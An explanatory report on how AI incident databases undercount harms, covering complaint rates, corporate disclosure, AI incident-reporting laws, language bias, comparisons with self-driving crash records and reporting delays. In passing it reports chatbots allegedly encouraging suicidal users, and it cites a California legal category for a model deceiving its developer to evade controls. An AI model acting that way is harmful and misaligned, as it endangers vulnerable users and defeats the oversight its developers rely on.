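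An applicant is unlikely to detect the fault. Suppose that a fair model would refuse 100 of every 1,000 applicants from those postcodes, and the faulty one refuses 120. Twenty people are wrongly refused a loan, but none of the 120 can tell from a rejection letter whether they are among the twenty. Only a comparison between groups could reveal the problem. An investigator would need about 3,800 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 12% with a standard statistical test. A lender may have that many, but an applicant or a local reporter does not.

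Harm can also build up within one person's use of a system. Jiao and colleagues discuss a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after a relationship lasting several months with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. They point out that such relationships can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. The death gave reporters an event to cover. If another teenager became dependent on a chatbot and gradually withdrew from friends, there might be no specific event for reporters to cover or for a database to record with a date.

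Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, told Booth that losses of privacy, the erosion of rights and misinformation are less obvious in any individual incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall". An incident database will tend to miss this cumulative harm because each incident is too small to attract a report.

Slow harms sometimes enter the database when somebody publishes a finding about them. The AIID has an entry, dated 5 December 2025, on a British facial recognition system that reportedly produced more false matches for Black and Asian people, and another on a Canadian tax agency's chatbot that reportedly gave wrong guidance at scale. In both cases, someone had to test the system or compare many of its answers to find the problem. An organisation that never runs such tests, or keeps the results to itself, is much less likely to appear in the database,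 however often its system fails.

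## Which harms are reported and found: private channels, language and country

People often know about AI harms that no incident database contains. Before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, ChatGPT reportedly flagged violent chats, but its developer, OpenAI, allegedly did not alert the police. Atherton lists the case among the AIID's additions from February to April. Without the shooting, the chats would probably not have become public.

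### Harms in private channels

Only the sender and recipient can read messages on an encrypted service such as WhatsApp, so neither the company nor journalists can search them for scams as they can with public posts. Phone calls are also closed to outsiders. Victims may also have reasons to stay silent. One AIID entry concerns a man in Wichita, Kansas, who was reportedly extorted with AI-generated nude images. To report such a crime, a victim has to tell strangers that the images exist.

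Conversations with chatbots are private too, but the company usually has a copy. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers screen conversations with fast automatic filters, send flagged ones to slower and more thorough software, and periodically review their logs. Providers may therefore know about many harmful conversations, but the public usually learns of one only if the user or a relative reveals it, often in a lawsuit. For example, after a Colorado man died by suicide in November 2025, a lawsuit filed the following January alleged that ChatGPT had romanticised his suicidal thoughts. A user who survives, or whose relatives never see the chat history, is much less likely to appear in a database.

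A company's workers sometimes know about a harm that the victims don't know about. Meta's AI smart glasses reportedly exposed intimate images and video to human reviewers in Kenya. The people in the footage had no obvious way to find out.

If a company settles confidentially before anyone files a lawsuit, the case can stay private for good because there may be no document for a database to cite. When the victim sues first, the complaint usually stays in the public court record even if the settlement terms are secret.

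### How often victims complain

Some of the best evidence on complaint rates concerns consumer fraud. Keith Anderson's *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021) used surveys conducted for the US Federal Trade Commission. It found that only 4.8% of victims had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles disputes between customers and businesses. The figure covers fraud in general, and victims of AI-assisted fraud may complain more or less often.

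A complaint also has to mention AI. In the FBI figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite, only about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints did so, although about 62,000 concerned cryptocurrency scams of a kind linked to AI. If all of those scams used AI, at most 7% of the victims who complained about them mentioned it. Combining the two percentages gives a pessimistic estimate for 1,000 victims of AI-assisted fraud:

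1,000 × 0.048 × 0.07 = about 3 complaints that mention AI

The true number could be many times higher, because nobody knows how many of the cryptocurrency scams used AI. Even when a complaint mentions AI, database editors have no case to record, because the FBI publishes totals, not individual complaints. An entry still depends on a victim, a prosecutor or a reporter making the case public.

### What companies disclose

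Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face liability for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether these companies reported AI incidents in their filings. Of the 9,001 incidents on their merged list, 2,230 involved at least one registered company, and 1,901 of those had filings both before and after the incident. The company itself reported the incident in 33 of those 1,901 cases (1.7%).

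The figure does not count disclosures that companies make elsewhere, such as in recalls, safety notices and blog posts. After an accident in October 2023, for example, the robotaxi company Cruise filed a recall with the US road-safety regulator for the software in all 950 of its vehicles. The figure also does not measure how many incidents companies kept private, because all 1,901 were already in a public database. The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

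In their securities filings, companies warned investors about the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a risk mainly when it could cost them money, through lawsuits, fines or lost revenue. Using securities filings to fill gaps in an incident database would therefore add more of the failures that hurt companies and very few of the harms to the public.

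It is often unclear which company should have reported an incident. In 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use (45%), Allmendinger and colleagues found no organisation named as providing or deploying the AI. Malicious use makes up 43% of all incidents on the merged list but only 8% of the 1,901 they could match to filings.

People affected by an incident often have to make it public themselves. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) traced who had disclosed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. Victims, witnesses and other members of the public were the most common source, while the companies and agencies that developed or used the systems disclosed few cases. A few incidents came from insiders or security researchers. In one, a whistleblower said that a self-driving vehicle company had kept its technology on the road despite known safety problems. In another,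 an ethical hacker exposed a data breach in a hiring chatbot. The sample includes only disclosed incidents, so it cannot show how often everyone involved kept quiet.

Other industries have done better by collecting reports from many groups. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic service staff supply 7% of all reports and add information to another 7%. AI has nothing comparable, and Wei and Heim note that most of the AIID's leading contributors come from civil society, with little involvement from industry or government.

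Pilots also have little reason to hide a bird strike, whereas an AI company that reports harm caused by its own product may expect a fine. Because the threat of punishment can discourage voluntary reports, Wei and Heim suggest separating reporting systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies responsible.

### Reports that stay with the authorities

Several laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but mostly to governments.

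| Law | Who must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
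| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for reporting on high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or for access to essential services. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules on these systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 73, which contains the reporting requirement, is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that define what counts as high-risk, so companies probably have little to report under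 it before December 2027.

Many older systems may remain exempt after that. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market by the new date will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if no one modifies them. For the next few years, then, a lack of official reports about hiring or welfare software will not be evidence that it is safe.

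*Article 73* covers four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident. The final deadline is counted from the day the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so no deadline starts if neither notices that a hiring tool discriminates.

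Reports go to national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet EU rules. These authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. The Commission could therefore build an EU-wide record, but Article 73 does not require it to publish one.

The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. They apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could have wide effects. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to file one. ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology news site, reported in summer 2026 that the AI Office was on track to gain its full enforcement role on 2 August. Under the July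 amendments, the AI Office will also receive incident reports about certain other AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

California's law covers a much narrower range of events. Sidhu and colleagues list four:

- unauthorised access to an advanced model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
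- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control over a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk

The fourth requires no injury, so California can learn about some dangerous events before anyone is hurt. Reports normally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 requires that office to produce an annual summary from 2027, but only with anonymised and aggregated information, so a database editor could not use it to write an entry about a particular case.

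New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version would have tied incidents to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The payments news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027.

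Most of the harms in the AIID fall outside these American laws. Cloning a daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping is not a critical safety incident. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is unlikely to qualify in California either, because it involves neither stolen weights nor loss of control. It might be reportable in the EU, where serious incidents include those that lead indirectly to a death. The same death could therefore be officially reported in the EU but not in California, and the public might never see the EU report.

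Few jurisdictions require companies to report AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that only the EU, California and New York had required reporting specific to AI incidents. Wei and Heim also count China, which since 2023 has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. That rule applies to such content even if it harmed nobody, and would not cover harm that a system caused through lawful content.

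India has rules on reporting cyberattacks and data breaches but no specific duty to report AI incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, give the example of an AI spam filter that blocks legitimate messages, which falls outside the existing rules because nobody has attacked the network or stolen data. They say telecom operators are often reluctant to disclose such failures for fear of harming their business and reputation. India has over a billion telecom subscribers, so such a fault could affect a great many people without being recorded anywhere.

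### Language

A database can also miss a publicly reported harm because of the language of the report. According to the OECD's *Methodological note*, the software that selected AIM's entries before November 2024 searched English-language news, so it would have missed a case covered only in Albanian. The AIID and AIAAIC accept submissions from anywhere, but they depend on someone who reads the local press and knows that the database exists. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the three databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

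Atherton tested what the AIID had been missing. Between February and April 2026, he searched news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans and elsewhere in southeastern Europe for incidents that the database had overlooked. The 109 incidents added in that period include at least ten from four countries:

| Country | Incidents | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 4 | Fake or manipulated videos of public figures, from 2023 and 2024 |
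| Bulgaria | 4 | Three fake medical advertisements from 2024, and a network of fake profiles that promoted a political party in 2026 |
| Albania | 1 | A fake video in which a doctor and a journalist promoted a "miracle" cream in 2025 |
| Kosovo | 1 | A fake video in which a cardiologist and a journalist promoted a treatment for high blood pressure |

One of the Croatian videos misused the likeness of the footballer Luka Modrić in 2023, more than two years before it entered the database. People had already noticed these fakes, attributed them to AI and published reports about them. The AIID lacked them only because no editor had seen those reports. A count of Croatian incidents in January 2026 would have missed all four.

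A second search, in Kosovo, produced at least 15 more entries between May and July. All 25 incidents from the two searches involve AI-generated or manipulated media, which may be partly because fact-checkers specialise in exposing false images and videos. The searches made the AIID's coverage of countries more even but probably increased its existing tilt towards deepfakes. Finding harms such as refused benefits, biased hiring tools or faulty medical devices in the same countries would require other sources, such as court rulings, decisions by data-protection authorities or complaints to an ombudsman.

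### Comparing countries

The Kosovo search shows how badly a count by country can mislead. The table locates the 122 incidents numbered 1471 to 1592 from their titles in Atherton's list and uses rounded population figures to calculate a rate.

| Country | Incidents | Population | Incidents per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 15 | 1.6 million | 94 |
| United States | at least 33 | 340 million | about 1 |
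| India | 7 | 1.45 billion | 0.05 |
| China | 2 | 1.4 billion | 0.01 |

Kosovo's recorded rate of AI harm is nearly 100 times the American rate because Atherton searched Kosovo's press for older cases. The gap does not show that people in Kosovo suffer AI harm that much more often.

The gap between the United States and India is harder to interpret. The American rate is about 20 times as high. The United States may have more AI incidents because it is richer and has more AI products. It could also have more entries because American lawyers file more lawsuits over AI, American companies attract more reporters, or the editors read more American news. These counts are not enough to tell which explanations are right. India's seven incidents and China's two are also too few to compare reliably with each other.

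Atherton's choices about where to search can have a large effect on such figures. Readers could judge the figures better if the editor recorded the outlets, languages, years and search terms for each search, and how many of the cases found were already in the database. For example, if the AIID already had 15 of 20 incidents found in a search of the Croatian press, its editors had been covering Croatia well. If it had only two, they had missed most of the incidents, and other countries with little English-language coverage might have similar gaps.

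Many datasets on armed conflict also rely on news reports, and researchers have found a way to measure the resulting bias. Nils Weidmann's *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016) compares news-based records of violence in Afghanistan with military records. The military recorded events whether or not a journalist heard about them, so the comparison showed which ones the press had missed, and where. The press was more likely to report events in areas with mobile phone coverage. Someone with only the news data might have concluded that mobile phones made an area more violent, when part of the difference came from better reporting. The bias was weaker for events with many casualties.

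The same method would work for AI incidents if researchers had a list of incidents from several countries that did not depend on press coverage. They could match the list to a database, calculate the share of incidents the database captured in each country, and test whether that share was lower where fewer journalists work or where news rarely appears in English. No published study appears to have done this for AI. Until one does, a comparison between countries is safer if it includes only deaths, which local and foreign reporters are both more likely to cover, although a reporter still has to learn that AI was involved.

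## Testing a database against compulsory crash reports

Self-driving cars are among the few uses of AI for which a government requires companies to report accidents. California requires companies to hold a permit to test these cars on public roads. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, a company had ten days to report any collision of a test car that damaged property or injured or killed someone. Companies also had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how many miles their test cars had driven in autonomous mode. Researchers can therefore compare an incident database with a record that does not depend on news coverage.

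Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the AIID in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They wanted to know whether someone with only the AIID could tell when the risk from self-driving cars was rising or falling. They found 75 incidents in the database between July 2014 and February 2025, covered by 565 news reports, and treated the DMV's collision reports as the closest available approximation to the truth.

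### How closely the two records matched

In the months that both records cover, the AIID recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month and the DMV 0 to 22 collisions. The DMV received 793 collision reports in all. Even if all 75 AIID incidents had been California collisions, which they were not, the database would have captured fewer than one in ten of the collisions reported to the DMV.

A database that always captured the same small share of crashes would still be useful for tracking trends, because its counts would tend to rise and fall with the official ones. To test this, Abraham and colleagues calculated the correlation between the database's monthly counts and the official monthly counts. A correlation of 1 means two series move perfectly in step, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. The result was 0.123, so changes in one series account for about 1.5% of the variation in the other.

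They then shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction, in case news coverage lagged behind the collisions. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and no shift produced a statistically significant result. The two-month lag is weak evidence of slow coverage, because the highest of 13 correlations will usually exceed a typical one by chance. Late coverage also should not change the month assigned to an incident if researchers date it by when it happened.

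The researchers also sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic mitigated" (persistent but under some control). The phase depends on whether there were any incidents, how the count compares with the average for the same series, and whether it is rising. The two records put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, or in 13 of 85 months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%, or about 8 months. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, is therefore

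(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Knowing the AIID phase for a month is almost no help in guessing the official one, but the definitions of the phases guarantee much of the disagreement. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence". No month in the official series fell into that phase, so the two records could not agree in any of the 46. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, or a third. If the official phases were as common in those 39 months as in the whole period, the records would agree 21% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.15, which is better than 0.062 but still poor.

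Abraham and colleagues also used software to find the months when the typical level of each series changed.

| Shift | DMV collision reports | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Yes | No |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | Yes | No |
| October 2022 | No | Yes |
| August 2023 | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The AIID series contained two of the five official shifts and one that the official series lacked. It did not show the official shift closest to a major change in the industry. In October 2023, Cruise suspended operations after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the following six months, the average level of incidents in the AIID rose slightly instead of falling. The rise, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in news coverage, was well within the range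 of chance.

### The trend per mile

Mileage reports let the researchers calculate a rate as well as a count. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The AIID has 39 incidents from the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. A straight line fitted to the monthly rates falls by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the 48 months, which would be a large improvement if it were real.

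The p-value for this trend is 0.274. If the true rate had not changed, random variation would still produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they accept that a trend exists. Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the number of incidents. That may be right, but these figures do not establish that the rate fell. The mileage also covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

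### How much of the mismatch comes from the comparison

The two records do not cover the same events. The 75 AIID incidents include crashes of Teslas with driver-assistance systems, which a human driver must supervise, and some events outside California, neither of which belong in the DMV's collision reports. They also include a wildfire incident involving the navigation app Waze, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented what its driver-assistance software could do. Better news coverage would not make such entries match a list of self-driving collisions.

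The official record also has gaps, because the reporting rule covered collisions only when a car was operating under a testing permit, not once it was in regular service. A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *AB3061*, would have required reports for both, but it did not become law. Newspapers cover robotaxi crashes whichever permit the car has, so a crash could appear in the AIID but not in the DMV record without either being wrong.

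Small numbers also weaken the correlation. Suppose that the AIID captured a purely random 7% of collisions, with no bias towards any kind of crash. Suppose also that the official count averages 9 a month, which is roughly 793 collisions over 85 months, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) of 5. The expected correlation would be

5 / √(5² + 9 × 0.93 / 0.07) = 0.42.

Even a perfectly fair sample of this size would therefore have a correlation far below 1, because whether a month has zero incidents or one is largely chance. The standard deviation is a guess based on the range of 0 to 22. Still, the observed correlation of 0.123 is well below 0.42, and with 85 months of data, chance alone probably does not explain the gap. Differences in scope and the way journalists choose stories likely explain much of the rest.

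Journalists prefer to cover severe crashes, whereas California's rule covered any collision that damaged property, even a scraped bumper. A database could therefore record nearly every serious crash and still barely correlate with a series made up mostly of minor ones. For example, if the AIID included 18 of 20 crashes that put someone in hospital but only 15 of 700 minor ones, it would be a good source on serious crashes but a bad one on collisions in general.

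Abraham and colleagues did not compare severe crashes separately. They tried weighting the AIID incidents by severity, but the ratings came from a field meant for national-security analysis. In that field, 96% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor and none severe, although people had died in well-known crashes in 2016 and 2018. Severe crashes may well match better, since reporting bias in the Afghan conflict data was weaker for events with many casualties. To find out, researchers would need to look in the AIID for each crash that killed or hospitalised someone. Comparing monthly totals is not enough, because two series can have the same total but record entirely different crashes.

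The paper gives the period of overlap as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but its statistics use 85. An 85-month period ending in February 2025 would start in February 2018. That earlier start would explain why the official range includes months without collisions, even though the paper states that California had at least one in every month from January 2019. The agreement figure also fits 85 months (13 of 85 is 15.3%) and cannot come from 74. The abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning repeats the kappa of 0.062 without giving dates. The stated start date is therefore probably a slip that does not affect the result. One list also dates the Cruise dragging to January 2023, nine months too early. This error could matter more, because if it is also in the data, the best-known incident is in the wrong month.

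### What expert readers added

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts reading AIID reports can find changes in risk that the statistical software did not detect. After removing the Tesla cases and those outside California, they read the remaining reports and identified three events that they thought marked such a change: a Waymo car's collision with a bus in February 2016, Cruise's first incident in June 2022, and a Cruise car's dragging of a pedestrian in October 2023. They deliberately did not consult the companies' mileage and safety reports.

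The readers already knew the history, however. Anyone who follows the industry knows that Cruise expanded in San Francisco and then stopped after the dragging, and would choose those events without opening the AIID. The dates also match only loosely. The 2016 collision predates the comparison period, and June 2022 is six months from the nearest official shift. Only October 2023 is close, two months after the August shift.

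A fairer test would use readers who know little about the companies, or a country whose history they have not followed. The readers would date any shifts before someone else compared their dates with the official record. The researchers would also need to decide in advance how close two dates must be to count as a match, because with five official shifts in about seven years, many guesses will fall near one of them.

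### The federal crash-reporting order

A second compulsory record covers the whole United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021. Its order covers self-driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a human driver stays fully attentive. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and the crash meets one of the thresholds in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

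| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |
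| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The $1,000 threshold took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another vehicle bumps into a stationary self-driving car. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that reports of minor "fender benders" are less likely to help investigators find a defect. That is a good reason for a regulator looking for dangerous cars, but it means that anyone counting crashes can't directly compare the number of reports before and after the change. If a fifth of earlier reports concerned such bumps, the number of reports would fall by 20% even if crashes were just as frequent.

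NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had no reportable crashes. A month without a report used to show that a company had failed to file. Now it can mean either that the company had no such crashes or that it missed one.

The order does not require companies to disclose how many cars they operate or how far the cars travel, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the federal record alone. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the data as statistically representative. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data can therefore report more crashes than a competitor simply because it knows about more of them. Self-driving cars usually record and transmit more data, so the federal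 record of their crashes is more complete.

### Crashes that companies reported late or incompletely

A legal duty to report does not ensure an accurate report. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then moved off, dragging the person about 20 feet. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise gave the agency a video the next day, but its written report that day and its follow-up on 11 October left out the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November. NHTSA asserted that the company had known about the dragging all along, and Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four of them. A count of crashes would have been correct the whole time, but for a month anyone judging severity from the written reports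 would have missed the most serious part.

Tesla's reports raise doubts about the compulsory count. Claims Journal (2025) reported in August that NHTSA was examining why Tesla had submitted some crash reports "several months or more" after the crashes, when they were due within one or five days of the company learning of them. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said that it had fixed it. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that October, NHTSA lists more than 100 potentially late reports. Citing a newspaper article, it also asks Tesla to explain why it had not reported a crash that killed four people. The letter shows that NHTSA used the news to check the compulsory record, but it doesn't prove that Tesla broke the rule, because the company reportedly blamed a drunk driver for that crash.

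Severe crashes may even be harder for an automatic system to report. In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, and that this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Journalists are most likely to cover those crashes. So when a driver-assistance crash is in the AIID but not in the federal record, the federal record could have omitted it by mistake.

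### When one record can judge another

Researchers who test a database against a compulsory record need to apply the same case definition to both. For self-driving cars, they could limit both lists to crashes in the United States in which the system was engaged and someone died or went to hospital. California has made this easier since 28 April 2026, when the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) began applying the federal collision rules to cars in regular service as well as test cars, and requiring monthly or quarterly mileage reports. But the old rule covered any property damage, so a drop in collision reports after April 2026 may come from the new threshold.

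Researchers also need enough detail to match individual crashes. NHTSA publishes the month of each crash but not the day, and companies can ask it to withhold the written description. The senators complain that only Tesla routinely makes this request. Without a day or a description, a researcher may not be able to tell which of several crashes in the same month a newspaper covered.

The compulsory record must also be complete, or at least its gaps must be unrelated to news coverage. The federal record does not fully meet this condition, because the order counts media reports and lawsuits among the ways a company can learn of a crash. Suppose that 100 reportable crashes occur and the press covers 20 of them, all of which enter the AIID. The company's own systems detect 60 of the 100, including 12 of the 20 that the press covered. The company learns of the other 8 from the press and reports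 all 68. The AIID then appears to have captured 29% of the crashes (20 of 68), when it captured 20% (20 of 100).

On its form, NHTSA asks how the company learned of each crash, so researchers can partly correct the error. If they leave out the 8 crashes that the company knew about only from the press, 60 remain, and the AIID has 12 of them, which gives the correct 20%. This works here because the company's systems were as likely to detect crashes that the press covered as those it didn't. If violent crashes disable the equipment and also attract reporters, the systems will miss a larger share of the crashes that the press covers, and the corrected figure will be too low. Researchers could use police or hospital records to find out how often that happens, since neither depends on the car's transmitter.

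## Reading a rise in incidents over time

The data company Statista used AIM to chart how many "AI-related content incidents" the media reported each month. According to Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* (2026), the monthly count rose from about 50 in early 2020 to more than 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. The article calls this tenfold rise a growing threat.

The tenfold rise in AIM's incident count could mean that harms rose tenfold and AIM captured a constant share of them, or that harms only doubled and the share it captured grew fivefold. To tell which, readers need to know when the incidents happened, how much attention reporters paid to AI, how hard editors searched, and whether the software or the rules changed.

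### Old events in new entries

Charting incidents by the date they were added to a database makes old events look new. Atherton gives the incident date for all but four of the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026.

| When the incident happened | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | 12 |
| 2025 | 41 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 |
| May to July 2026 | 56 |
| No date given | 4 |

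Only 56 of the 148 entries (38%) are known to describe incidents that happened in the three months when the editors added them. The previous batch had 109 entries, so a chart by date of entry would show a 36% rise. Atherton explains that the new batch came partly from working through older reporting, including reports of harm involving chatbots. For example, five consecutive entries concern people who reportedly used ChatGPT in connection with violent crimes. Four of the five crimes took place between February and May 2025, but a chart by date of entry would place all five in the middle of 2026.

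Sorting incidents by the date they happened avoids this error, but past totals then keep growing. Someone who counted the AIID's 2025 incidents at the end of April 2026 would have found 41 more three months later. Counts for the latest months will also be too low. The batch has 28 incidents from May, 13 from June and 15 from July. Eight of the May incidents come from the search in Kosovo, and editors may keep finding incidents from June and July for years.

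AIM gathers news within days, so it has a smaller backlog, but it can give an old harm the date of new coverage. For example, on 23 November 2026 the OECD site listed a lawsuit by Virginia and Oregon over sexual images that Grok had allegedly generated. Grok was already producing sexualised images in large numbers around the start of that year.

### Measuring and correcting the delay

The reporting delay is the time between a harm and its entry in a database. Most published figures measure something slightly different.

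| Incidents | What the researchers measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars in the AIID | From incident to news report | Mean 170 days |
| Deepfakes in the AIID after 2021 | From incident to news report | Median 1 day, mean 17 days |
| Merged list of three databases | From start of harm to date in the database | Median 117 days, middle half 5 to 485 days |

The mean delay before a report appeared was ten times as long for self-driving cars as for deepfakes. A few very late reports can pull a mean far above the median, and the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the self-driving delays implies a median of only about 17 days.

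In the merged list, delays vary so much that few incidents have a delay close to the median. Allmendinger and colleagues also had to mix two kinds of date. Of the 1,901 incidents they compared with company filings, they dated 1,036 by when the harm began and 865 by the date in the database. A monthly chart of these incidents could therefore show two harms many months apart even though they began on the same day.

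Abraham and colleagues measure the delay only until a news report appears, but an editor may not create the database entry until much later. The median incident date in Atherton's list is late March 2026. The editors added the entries between 1 May and 31 July, so the median delay from incident to entry was between five weeks and a little over four months.

Epidemiologists correct for delay with nowcasting, which estimates how many recent cases have not yet been reported. The analyst uses older months with nearly complete records to work out what share of cases had been reported after one month, two months and so on. Dividing a recent month's count by the matching share gives the expected total. If editors normally enter 40% of a month's incidents within three months, and they have entered 24 by then, the expected total is 24 / 0.40 = 60.

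| Time since the month in question | Share normally entered | Entries so far | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 24 | 60 |
| 2 months | 25% | 15 | 60 |
| 1 month | 10% | 6 | 60 |

Without the correction, incidents would seem to fall by 75% even though nothing changed. But the correction is least reliable for the latest month. Allowing for chance, the 60 in the first row could be anything from about 40 to 80, and the 60 in the last row could be from about 15 to 105. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues never multiply a month's count by more than five.

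Nowcasting fails if the delay in entering incidents changes. Suppose the editors used to enter 40% of incidents within three months but, with more help, now enter 60%. If 60 incidents occur, 36 will be entered by then, and dividing by the old 40% gives 90, a 50% rise even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

Estimating delays from recent incidents also makes them look too short. Abraham and colleagues found that 97.7% of the deepfake incidents after 2021 were in the news within four months. But their copy of the database dates from October 2025, so an incident from June 2025 could not have shown a delay much longer than four months. Delays of several years were common for incidents before 2019.

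Even a perfect correction for late entries estimates only how many entries the database will eventually have, not how many harms occurred, because it leaves out incidents that are never recorded.

### Press attention

The OECD says above AIM's chart that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) described the share as stable. Either way, much of the increase in incidents has coincided with rapid growth in AI news overall.

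The OECD measures incidents as a share of all AI-related news events, which include product launches and company results, so a fall in that share does not show that AI has become safer. For example, if incidents rise from 50 to 500 a month while AI news events rise from 5,000 to 60,000, the share falls from 1% to 0.83%. Harms may have risen tenfold while business news grew even faster, or they may have stayed level while more reporters looked for them.

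The same problem affects comparisons between types of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. If a theme's share halved while total coverage grew tenfold, the theme would still have five times as many reports as before.

Drug regulators have faced similar surges, because they rely partly on doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, changed the inactive ingredients of the tablets it sold in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. The national monitoring centre had received very few complaints about the drug in three decades, but after heavy news coverage it received more than a thousand within two years. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets,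 but others probably connected common symptoms, such as tiredness, with a drug that was in the news.

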